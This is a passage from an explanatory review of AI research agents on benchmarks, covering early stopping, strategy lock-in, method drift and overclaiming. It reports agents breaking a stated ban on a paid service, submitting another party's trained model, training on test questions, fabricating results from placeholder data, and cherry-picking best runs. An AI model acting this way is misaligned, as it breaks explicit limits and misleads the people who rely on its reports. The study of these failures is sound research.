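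The agents could read the code of strong human methods, but usually failed to match the best of them. On a scale where the worst human method on a measure gets 0 and the best normally gets 50, the best human methods averaged 42.6 over all research areas. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of five models, averaged 28.1 on its first attempts and 36.0 after up to three tests, which closed about half of the gap. When the researchers asked for tuning instead of a new method, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same, but the weaker models improved.

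Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they could see and presented the result as new. That looks more like a shortage of ideas than a failure to test them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a similar weakness in systems that carry out whole projects. When it ran only the idea-proposing part of these systems, their ideas were the most feasible it measured, but those from Sakana AI's AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, were also the least original.

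Lyu and colleagues also tested how well agents choose experiments, using five tasks on training language models. Normally, an agent could test three full-size versions of its method. The new setup let it divide the computing power for two of those tests among up to 20 smaller ones, choosing the model size and amount of training for each. Human researchers often work this way, and it gave the agents strictly more choice. Scores generally fell, and the only model to improve was GPT-5.4, which used little of its budget. Five tasks are too few to rank the models, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the general drop.

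*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, counted how often agents try to change a method at all. It gave agents ten research codebases and asked them to improve the training algorithm in each. An agent had four hours on one GPU to edit the code and try it with a quick test. The evaluators then ran the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a measure that the agent couldn't run.

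A language model sorted the 263 submissions with an identifiable change. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only the settings of the run, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. In the other 122, the agent had also changed how the model learned, for instance by replacing the loss function. On the benchmark's scale, where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226 and the rest averaged 0.126.

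Some of the bolder changes were very successful. In one task, a model learned to solve board puzzles by trial and error. Several agents instead worked out the best move for each position and trained the model to copy those moves, which produced a perfect score. Without this task, the two averages are much closer, at 0.182 and 0.128. Chi and colleagues also note that stronger systems change the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of changing it. They did not test human researchers, and a perfect score may be impossible on many of the tasks, so the low averages are weak evidence of how agents compare with people.

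Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much an agent works through before it acts. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues think that higher effort mainly makes agents willing to attempt this harder kind of change. But that doesn't explain all of the improvement in scores, because the typical number of tests within the four hours also rose from 4 to 16 in the systems that ran in Codex, and fewer submissions failed outright across the study. Since the tendency to avoid harder changes varies so much with one setting, it is unlikely to be a fixed limit on what the models can do.

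### Where small steps beat the human record

On some problems, a long series of small changes works very well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. One version of the contest counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser, schedules, starting weights and some hyperparameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents completed about 10,000 runs on this version in two weeks. The agent with Claude Opus 4.7 cut the number of steps to 2,930, against a human best of 2,990. The agent with GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

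The contest suits this kind of search. One number defines success, and Bakouch (2026) points out in *the era of (auto) research* that beating the last record makes a natural reward for a model. Each test also takes little compute. The 10,000 runs took about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 each. The final runs in *AI4AI-Bench* can take 12 GPU-hours, so 10,000 of those could take 120,000. An agent that can run thousands of tests can find improvements too small or too unlikely to be worth looking for with 20.

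The agents had some help from human competitors' progress. The best public record was 3,225 steps when the experiment began, and humans had also improved on it a lot by the time the agents passed 2,990. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, an automated summary of the experiment, says the agents were good at tuning and recombining methods but needed the new human records to keep improving.

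Prime Intellect then ran a larger trial, with 153 runs by 18 models, described in its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Anthropic's Fable 5 got the best result. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists its best score as 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 by the end of a run that lasted more than a week, so it kept finding improvements long after the first day. According to Plushcap's summary of the trial, also titled *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, people had by then claimed a record of 2,600 steps, and even the leading models had mostly found techniques that were already known.

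## When agents stop, give up or fail to start over

In the NanoGPT speedrun, Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week. Many agents, however, stop within hours, with most of their time left and the goal unmet. Others work to the end but drop a good idea after one bad result, or spend all their time on a bad idea. These are different errors, and fixing one may not fix another.

### Three errors in one project

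Premature stopping means ending the whole project while the goal is unmet and useful time and budget remain. Premature abandonment means dropping one idea on evidence too weak to reject it. Failure to backtrack means continuing with a failing approach instead of returning to an earlier choice. Backtracking can be local, where the agent redoes one step, such as undoing a change that lowered the score, or project-level, where it replaces the whole approach.

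One agent can make all three errors. Suppose an agent has 20 hours to find a learning-rate schedule that raises a small model's test score by 2 points. In the first hour it tries a promising schedule once and drops it after a slightly lower score, which is premature abandonment. It then spends eight hours adjusting another schedule that never beats the original, which is a failure to backtrack. In hour ten it writes up a small, doubtful gain and stops, which is premature stopping. If the scaffold made it continue, it might well spend the remaining ten hours adjusting the same schedule.

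Stopping early can also be right. Suppose the agent instead tests several schedules with 16 runs each and finds that none of them makes a noticeable difference. Half the budget remains, but the only ideas left need a larger model than the hardware can train. The agent should stop and report this. If it has to continue, it can only repeat runs, which will eventually produce a false success. When the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 runs of a useless schedule will on average be 2.8 points above its true score, enough to appear to meet the goal. An evaluator can't easily tell this case from premature stopping, because the logs look much alike, and would have to work out whether any experiment worth running was left.

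### How often a good idea looks bad

Suppose a method truly gains 1 point and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the agent trains n models with the method and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/n). With one run each, this is 2.12 points, so the better method scores below the baseline 32% of the time.

The last column of the table shows what the agent should believe after such a result if it first thought the method was equally likely to gain 1 point or have no effect.

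| Runs on each side | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the better method looks worse | Chance that the method works, after it looked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 32% | 39% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 17% | 26% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 3% | 6% |

One bad result should lower the agent's confidence in an idea only from 50% to 39%, which is too little to justify dropping it. Settling the question would take 16 runs on each side of the comparison, or 32 in total. A rule that needs fewer runs is to run each method once and drop it only if it loses by more than 2 points. This would wrongly reject only 8% of the methods that gain a point, but it would keep 83% of those that have no effect. An agent on a small budget will therefore lose some good ideas however carefully it works. It should at least record the ideas it drops as untested, so that it can return to them later.

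More runs don't help if the code is broken. Suppose half of all first implementations of a working method contain a bug that cancels its effect. Then after a negative result from 16 runs on each side of the comparison, there is still a 35% chance that the method works. Fable 5.1 probably made this mistake when it gave up on SDPO in InnovationEval.

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe the same habit in their own system, which has separate agents for proposing ideas, running experiments, checking the work and writing papers. They used it in more than ten fields over three months and report that its agents would conclude from one negative result that an idea was infeasible, when a bug was the more likely explanation. In their main robotics project, a crucial comparison failed 13 times on two servers before it produced valid data.

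This is good evidence that agents sometimes abandon work too early, but weak evidence of how often they do or how hard the problem is to fix. The builders give examples rather than rates, and they contradict themselves. In one place they list the error as visible and fixable with an extra checking loop, and in another as invisible to the system and not fixable by any change to its architecture. They also dropped many ideas deliberately. They ended one project after 30 rounds because its results were sound but too slight for a paper, then started three more and abandoned two. The failed project left them a working test setup and a record of which models failed at what, and they used that record to find the next idea.

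### Stopping with hours to spare

The best early evidence on stopping comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of each of 20 machine learning papers, writing the code from scratch. An AI judge graded the work against detailed checklists that the papers' authors helped write. Every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting either that the work was complete or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

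Starace and colleagues then built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to finish and prompted the model to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and that of its smaller o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the scaffold changed both the prompts and the option to finish, these scores don't isolate the effect of either. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Claude also had the least to gain from losing the option to finish, since it had rarely finished early.

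Extra time alone did little to raise o1's score. With 36 hours instead of 12, it reached only 26.0%, and in a comparison on four papers its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. For this reason, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a version of the benchmark that grades only the code, capped runs with both scaffolds at one hour.

Newer models stop early too. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. The task has no natural finishing point, because a higher score is always better, but most agents stopped well before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex took an average of 53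 minutes at medium reasoning effort. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten hours.

The unused hours mattered more for some agents than for others. Among agents on the same scaffold, those that ran longer scored higher, though this may only mean that better models also run longer. Varying the time limit for the same agent was a stronger test. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. But when Rank and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, its runs lengthened from about four hours to five and a half and its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%. They attribute the drop to the extra text, which forced more compaction.

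In April 2026, PostTrainBench added separate leaderboard entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. That same month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) said the model "keeps going until it's done". That description can be accurate even if the model stops early, because the model itself determines when it is done.

Scores on the benchmark have since risen, but this doesn't show that newer models use more of their time, because an agent can also score higher by using each hour better. In March, the best agent averaged 23.2% over the four base models, compared with 51.1% for the versions that professional teams had trained. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four, compared with 44.8% for the professional version.

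Agents can also stop experimenting and start writing the paper while the run continues. In Agon's robotics project, the researchers required six measures to reach statistical significance before any writing began. One night an auditing agent cleared the project for writing after confirming that the result folders existed and held the right number of files. It had not opened the files, and more than thirty contained only placeholders. By morning the agents had drafted a paper about results that did not exist. None of the six measures had passed, and nobody had started the four lines of research that the humans had asked for.

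Sun and colleagues interpret such episodes as a loss of motivation after repeated failure, which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. This episode also has a simpler cause, which is weak auditing. An auditor that opened a single file would have caught the problem.

### Sending the agent back to work

A scaffold can prevent premature stopping fairly easily with an outer loop that catches the model's final message, checks the remaining time and budget, and prompts the model to continue. Some coding tools offer a similar "goal mode", in which the user states a goal and the software keeps prompting the model until the goal is met or the budget runs out.

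These loops produce more work, but the work may be no better. When Kirgis and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in an outer loop for their shadow evaluations, its paper still contributed nothing new. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) supports this point with later results on PaperBench. It presents AiScientist, a scaffold designed to preserve and reuse what earlier steps of a project found (unrelated to Sakana AI's similarly named system). With GLM-5, AiScientist beat the best competing scaffold by 11.15 points. It cost $12.20 per paper, while IterativeAgent cost $54.90 and scored well below it.

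A short run does not always mean a poor result. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 engineering and research tasks, with the same scaffold and time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The average number of versions a model submitted for testing ranged from 2.5 to 16. The model that averaged 2.5 had an average best score of 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.680 of a model that averaged 10.

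Long unsuccessful runs also give agents more opportunities to cheat. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one base model, then submitted a finished model that someone else had trained. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on generating training data with OpenAI's paid service, but used the service for that anyway after hours of failed training. No outer loop was forcing these agents to continue, but such a loop would put more agents through long unsuccessful runs, so it should let an agent finish by reporting a failure and the evidence for it.

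### Staying with the first strategy

An agent that works to the last minute can still spend every hour on the wrong approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, measured how often this happens in 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench. They define a strategy as a choice of training algorithm, source of data and sequence of training stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate, the format of the data or a bug fix, counts as execution. The distance between an agent's best score and the best possible score then splits into two parts:

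total gap = (best possible score − best score the first strategy can reach) + (best score the first strategy can reach − agent's score)

For example, if an agent scored 55 with a strategy that could reach 60, and the best strategy could reach 80, better execution could gain at most 5 points. The other 20 would require a new strategy.

Agents almost never changed strategy between training runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 consecutive pairs (2.1%). Even on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems where final scores stayed close to zero, the agent that switched most often did so only 10.6% of the time. The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly began with supervised fine-tuning of the whole model, training all its weights on example answers, while Codex mostly began with methods that train only a small number of weights.

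Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which seems generous, since by their own count only 900 of the 1,338 runs started any training. But the low rate of switching is striking, and they then tested possible reasons for it. They used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with one small base model and three tests: school mathematics, short programming problems and AIME.

To see whether the agent lacked experience, the researchers gave it a journal of past experiments, a library of advice on training and a helper that diagnosed each trained model. With these, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the professionally trained version, up from 48.6%. But it kept to its strategy, adopting all 22 of the helper's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming test, the helper repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, in which a model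 learns from the scores of its own attempts, and the journal showed that supervised fine-tuning had stopped producing gains. The agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 versions in a row with supervised fine-tuning.

More computation didn't change this either. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

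When a human reviewed the plan before training, the agent adopted a different strategy and then stuck to that one. When the human told it to switch strategies partway through, it scored higher on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points, than a copy that continued alone from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent carried out the unfamiliar strategy competently and extended it.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent falls short because it doesn't decide to reopen its strategy. The record of 0 out of 21 supports this, because the agent had the alternatives available. But a human chose when to switch, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would do better by switching more often on their own. The result may also be out of date, because Lim and colleagues left out Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which in preliminary tests either gave very uneven results or trained on the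 test questions.

Agents are better at local backtracking, though how well they do it depends on the task. Li and colleagues scored how well agents kept their best result and recovered after a change made things worse. The average score was above 0.9 out of 1 on puzzles and on low-level GPU programming, but only 0.743 on model development tasks. On those same tasks, the agents were at their best at producing code that ran. Keeping a record of past attempts usually helped the next attempt, but it could also carry over a wrong conclusion to the agent and keep it working on a mediocre solution.

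### Possible causes

Training may cause these failures. If developers reward a model for finished answers and never for a well-judged change of plan, it should learn to finish quickly and avoid risky changes. This would explain why models with the same tools, instructions and time limit behaved so differently in PaperBench's first scaffold, and why agents avoid switching strategies, which might leave them with nothing to submit. But other differences between the models could produce the same pattern. No one in these studies trained one model under different rewards, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

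Agents are also bad at estimating how much they can do in a given time. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.5 saw on the timer that it had almost ten hours left, then started a training job that needed nearly 15. The job timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and eventually raised the model's score on the programming test from 0% to 37.3%. Agon's agents would submit a job they expected to take five hours, come back five hours later, and find that it had crashed in the first few seconds. Giving agents a visible clock isn't enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluations also had one and left much of their budgets unused.

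Poor time estimates could lead an agent to think it has no time for a second approach. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the agent had enough time to benefit from switching approaches but did not switch without being prompted. Testing whether poor estimates were responsible would require asking agents how long each alternative would take and comparing their answers with the actual times.

Prompts that demand a deliverable are a weaker explanation for early stopping. They may encourage an agent to submit something when it has nothing good, as Kimi K2.5 did. But agents in PostTrainBench are told to get the highest possible score, yet they stop hours early. Agon's agents had a rule against writing before they had the evidence, and they still produced the empty paper. Wording surely matters to some extent, since new prompts contributed to the change in PaperBench scores.

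Lim and colleagues found that the agent was especially unlikely to change strategy once it had put a lot of time and computing into one. This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy in people, but the model may simply be continuing the pattern in a context window that is by then full of one approach. When Sun and colleagues gave a single model with no history a snapshot of the project with the empty files, it noticed the problem at once. A fresh model might be equally quick to see that a strategy has failed, although that is much harder than finding empty files.

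Lim and colleagues recommend making a change of strategy an explicit decision and rewarding it. Some scaffolds already keep track of alternatives. DataMaster, one of several systems described in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), keeps competing ways of preparing the data in a tree and records what it learns from each. Suggesting an alternative probably isn't enough, since the agent turned down all 21 suggestions. A scaffold could instead reserve part of the agent's budget for a different strategy.

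## Debugging and keeping to the planned method

Agents rarely decide to change strategy, but they often end up running something other than what they planned. The change usually happens during coding, after something has gone wrong, and the final report may not mention it. "Weak debugging" can refer to this problem, to failing to fix a crash, or to failing to notice a bug, but the three are different.

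### Crashes, wrong numbers and swapped methods

A loud fault stops the program. For example, if one layer of a network takes 512 numbers but receives 256, the training script exits with an error message. The agent then knows that something is wrong and can check a repair by running the script again.

A silent fault lets the program finish and report a wrong number. Suppose a model classifies 70% of unseen examples correctly, but a faulty split also puts 30% of the test examples into the training data. If the model memorises those, its measured accuracy will be 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 79%, which is 9 points too high, and the agent will get no error message.

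Method drift is when an agent runs into a difficulty and swaps the planned method for an easier one. Suppose the plan is to test a new optimiser on a billion-parameter model, and the job runs out of memory. The agent switches to a model a hundred times smaller and gets a clean result. The code has no bug, but the result answers a different question. The swap is dangerous because it removes the error message just as a real repair would. It does little harm if the agent reports the change and limits its conclusions to what it ran.

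### Four attempts at a paper

Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe several cases of drift in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They built a pipeline of six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to take research from proposing ideas to outlining the paper, with Claude Code writing and running the experiments. Of the four ideas they took forward, three failed and one became a published paper.

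The first project aimed to teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The pipeline required the whole implementation to be in one file, and in two runs the model reduced the project to a prototype. It once described this prototype as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton". The model also kept going back to an abandoned Hanabi library because it attributed unrelated errors to the correct one. The project never got past this stage.

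The second is the clearest case of drift. The plan was to train a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, together with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop gave it many at once. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and the cloud service's time limits cut it off. Claude Code then dropped the tree search, the project's main idea, and wrote a standard reinforcement-learning method that it called "vastly more efficient".

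The pipeline's evaluation agent caught this substitution, but only after the experiment. It also found that the test was too easy. Both the new method and the baseline avoided almost every failure, so even a faithful implementation could not have shown an advantage.

Two silent bugs ruined the third project, which tested a new training signal for a world model called Dreamer. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different framework and mistakenly fed it zeros instead of the real rewards, so the part of the model that learns from rewards learned nothing. A separate command stopped the new training signal from reaching the part it was supposed to train. The baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made comparing the new signal against it meaningless. Checking the baseline against its published score before adding the new signal would have exposed the first bug.

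The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by checking whether the model gave inconsistent answers. The detector failed, and the pipeline turned the project into a study of why it failed. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea partly because it was easy to implement, so its success doesn't show that the agents had overcome drift. People also had to point out degenerate results and tone down the paper's claims.

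They sort these problems into six failure modes:

- falling back on tools and formats that were common in the training data;
- implementation drift;
- losing track of earlier decisions;
- declaring success despite obvious failures;
- lacking the practical knowledge of a field;
- poor taste in experimental design.

They attribute drift to the coding agent treating a long training time as an error and trying to fix it by changing the method. A slow job may need more time or a faster implementation of the same method, but switching to a simpler method also removes the delay.

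Trehan and Chopra propose four remedies. Early plans should leave out technical details, which tend to tie the agent to outdated tools. Every stage should include a check against raw results rather than the agent's summary of them. Agents should plan for failure, for instance by writing the code and running it as separate tasks, and should log everything they do. Separating writing from running is probably the most useful against drift, because the code can be compared with the plan before the experiment runs. But they did not test the system with and without each remedy, and four projects are too few to show how common each failure is.

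### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* has more tasks and a numerical score. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 30 questions about the behaviour of language models, three times each, and compared their conclusions with the published ones. The score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of the agent's claims that match the published findings, with recall (R), the share of the published findings that the agent recovered:

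F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, an agent that gets half of its claims right and recovers 40% of the findings scores 44 out of 100.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4 had the highest average score, at 46.7, followed by Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the smaller o4-mini. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so current models may do much better. Results varied a lot between runs. On one question, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which means two runs scored 100 and the third scored 0.

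Wang and colleagues traced each error to a stage of the research, using a language model to propose labels and then reviewing them. Four of their classes matter most here:

| Error class | Example |
|---|---|
| Method deviation | The agent leaves out a control that the original researchers used |
| Unsound implementation | The code fails to extract the models' final answers, so every accuracy is zero |
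| Too few samples | The agent runs a handful of examples and treats them as the full experiment |
| Wrong conclusion from a correct run | The agent reports that accuracy falls later in a text and misses the recovery at the end |

Method deviation in this sense mostly measures poor experimental design rather than drift. The agents never saw the published method, so they could depart from it while following their own plans perfectly.

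One question was whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, all the agents skipped the first step, and none had an average score above 34.2. But in one report they reprint, the agent claims to have removed those signs and found no significant difference between groups. Either the agent misreported its work or Wang and colleagues were wrong that every agent skipped the step. That agent was also able to read only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 responses, which may have left too little data to detect a difference.

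The scoring could penalize agents for valid findings that the original paper missed, but this seems to have been rare. Only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the published result or were unrelated to the question.

On ten extra tasks about computer vision and neural networks, which needed more computation, the main source of failure shifted from planning to writing and running the code. Codex averaged 30.2 on these tasks, while OpenHands scored 23.4 with o4-mini and 13.3 with GPT-5.

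### Rerunning published code

Agents have become better at getting existing research code to work. The hardest version of CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data, and the agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 19% in 2024. The scores in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) include 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold.

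By June 2026, agents had little room left to improve on the benchmark. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other agents solved 38. Two agents also got perfect scores on 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

Better models explain only part of this rise. GPT-5 itself went from 26.7% to 84.6% when it ran in Codex on the corrected version, so the change of scaffold and the corrections to the tasks must account for much of the difference.

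Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without any generative AI. Working without the agent took about twice as long. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it, and it fully or partly overcame 112 of 114 obstacles. Agents in the shadow evaluations likewise repaired rented GPU machines without help. But the researchers did not check whether the reproduced numbers were correct, so the experiment is evidence only about faults that are obvious when they occur.

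Reproduction also leaves out much of the difficulty of research, because the agent receives working code and a fixed method. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 could not match SDPO even when it had the paper, because it had to build and tune the method itself.

### How much is still crashes

Three models in four scaffolds made 390 attempts at the corrected benchmark, and Nadgir and colleagues classified all 56 failures. The table groups the causes by whether the agent got stuck or returned a wrong answer.

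| Cause of failure | Claude Code and Codex (156 attempts) | OpenCode (117) | CORE-Agent (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on errors, missing software or gave up | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| Program too slow | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong calculation, measure or rounding | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answer format | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, agents got stuck in 27 cases and gave a wrong answer in 25 because of a silent fault or a substitute method. But most of the stuck runs came from OpenCode. In Claude Code and Codex, agents got stuck in only 3 of 156 attempts (about 2%).

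Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Code on 221 tasks from social science papers. It always got the code to run and answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, so all of its errors came from code that finished. Codex got only 62.1% right, failed to finish 17.8%, and gave wrong answers on the other 20.1%. Missing packages and file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers caused many of the failures. The same version of Codex's model had solved 38 of 39 tasks for Nadgir and colleagues, so its ability to deal with crashes must depend heavily on the software environment.

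Substituting an easier method is risky even when the goal is just to reproduce a number. In the CORE-Bench runs, agents got the correct answer 95.2% of the time when they made targeted repairs to the original code, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned it and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of agents rewriting the hardest code.

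On one task, GPT-5.4 in Codex traced a crash in the data-loading program to an overlong file path, changed one setting and got the right answer. Given the same task in CORE-Agent, the model found the data folder empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

Agents also seem to judge their work by how many commands failed. Nadgir and colleagues asked five Codex agents how confident they were in their answers. Their average confidence was 32.1%, although 93% of the answers were correct. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands did not predict wrong answers. An agent that judges its work this way will be less confident because of bugs it has already fixed and will miss bugs that never produced an error.

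In open-ended work, agents often have to write the evaluation code as well as the method, which leaves more room for unnoticed errors. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, that ran 33 experiments with a broken conversion between units of error. Its scores ranged from zero to infinity, but it found the problem only after the budget had run out. Hogan and colleagues use a separate agent to check the evaluation code before experiments begin. In a project on exchange rates, this agent caught a calculation that used the current day's closing price before it would have been known.

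Agents' experiments still crash. In AlphaLab's trials on training language models, 38% of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, mainly because of changes in a programming library. Some crashes result from the plan itself. *MLReplicate* (2026) describes an agent that built a model for text, images and sound when its data contained only text, then wasted its debugging attempts. But agents can usually recover from individual crashes. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), errors that agents never fixed made up a small fraction of final failures, and leading models more often failed by scoring below the baseline.

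For a strong agent in a good scaffold, crashes probably account for a small minority of failed projects, though they still use up time and runs. Engineering faults were also rare in Fei and colleagues' 800 research runs, but code that departed from the reported method was common. Those departures include both deliberate substitutions and coding mistakes, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining problem is drift from the planned method and how much is silent faults.

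## Claiming more than the results show

An agent that has swapped its method or found nothing does little harm if it reports this plainly, but agents often don't. Overclaiming means reporting a result as stronger, more general or more novel than the evidence supports. An agent can overclaim even when every number in its report is correct, for example by measuring a gain of 0.4 points on one small model and writing that its method improves language models.

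### The borders of overclaiming

Fabrication means reporting a number that no experiment produced, but some cases fall between fabrication and overclaiming. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that reported results from ten random seeds when it had run nine. The agent invented the tenth run, but the average it reported was real, and a tenth run would hardly have changed it.

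Overclaiming differs from reward hacking in that it concerns what an agent writes about its score, not how it got the score. An agent that reruns a useless method until one run scores well is reward hacking, because the score rose without the method improving. It also overclaims if it reports that run without mentioning the others, but not if it writes "best of ten runs, average unchanged".

In an honest error, the agent has good reason to believe what it reports but is wrong. If test examples leak into the training data and inflate the measured accuracy, reporting that accuracy is an honest error as long as nothing in the logs revealed the leak. Reporting it is overclaiming if the agent read a warning about duplicate examples and ignored it. The case is harder to classify if the warning was in a log the agent never opened, because the agent didn't know about the leak but would have known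 if it had read the log.

Agents can also claim too little. An agent could write that its new schedule "may help some models under some conditions", which tells the reader nothing because no result could contradict it. A narrow claim, such as "a gain of 0.4 points on this model, averaged over ten runs", is something a reader can use and check. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and found fabricated results in the agents' papers. It also found that a reviewer with access only to the manuscript systematically favoured honest but narrow framings. An agent trained to please such a reviewer might learn to make claims too small to be worth making.

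### The best of ten reruns

The easiest way to overclaim with real numbers is to run a method many times and report the best score. Suppose a method has no effect, so that it and the baseline both average 60, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

expected best score = 60 + 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 62.3

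The agent can then report a gain of 2.3 points from a method that has no effect. With three runs the expected gain would be 1.3 points, and with a hundred it would be 3.8. If the agent ran the baseline only once, its best run has a 10 in 11 chance of beating it.

Picking the best run separately on each dataset makes this worse. With three datasets and independent noise, choosing the single run with the best average inflates that average by about 1.3 points, while taking the best score on each dataset, even from different runs, inflates it by the full 2.3. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents in InnovationEval chose the results they submitted by taking the best score on each dataset.

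A fair report would give the number of runs, the average and the spread for both the method and the baseline. It might read: "Over ten runs each, our method averaged 60.2 and the baseline 60.0. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.2 to 1.6, so we found no evidence of a gain." This negative result is useful because it makes a gain of much more than 1.6 points unlikely. To check whether its best run reflected a real gain, the agent can repeat the method with ten new seeds. In this example, the new average would be about 60.

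### Where the figure of 80% comes from

In MLR-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge with access to the code found that Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. The benchmark divides research into four stages: proposing an idea, expanding it into a detailed proposal, running the experiments and writing the paper. Chen and colleagues tested models on ideas and proposals for all 201 tasks, but tested experiments on only these ten. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 80%, but with so few tasks, the true rate for that agent could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

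According to the logs, an experiment would crash or need software that the agent couldn't install, and the agent would then write a program that generated plausible fake results. It did this even when told not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers alone, caught some cases because the numbers made no sense. In one paper, random guessing scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The AI judge caught more cases by reading the code and logs.

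Chen and colleagues also looked for factual errors in ten papers from their own scaffold, MLR-Agent, and ten from AI Scientist-v2. Language models flagged the errors, and people verified them. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code did not implement. Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. Half of MLR-Agent's papers cited work that doesn't exist.

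### Newer models and numbers from the wrong run

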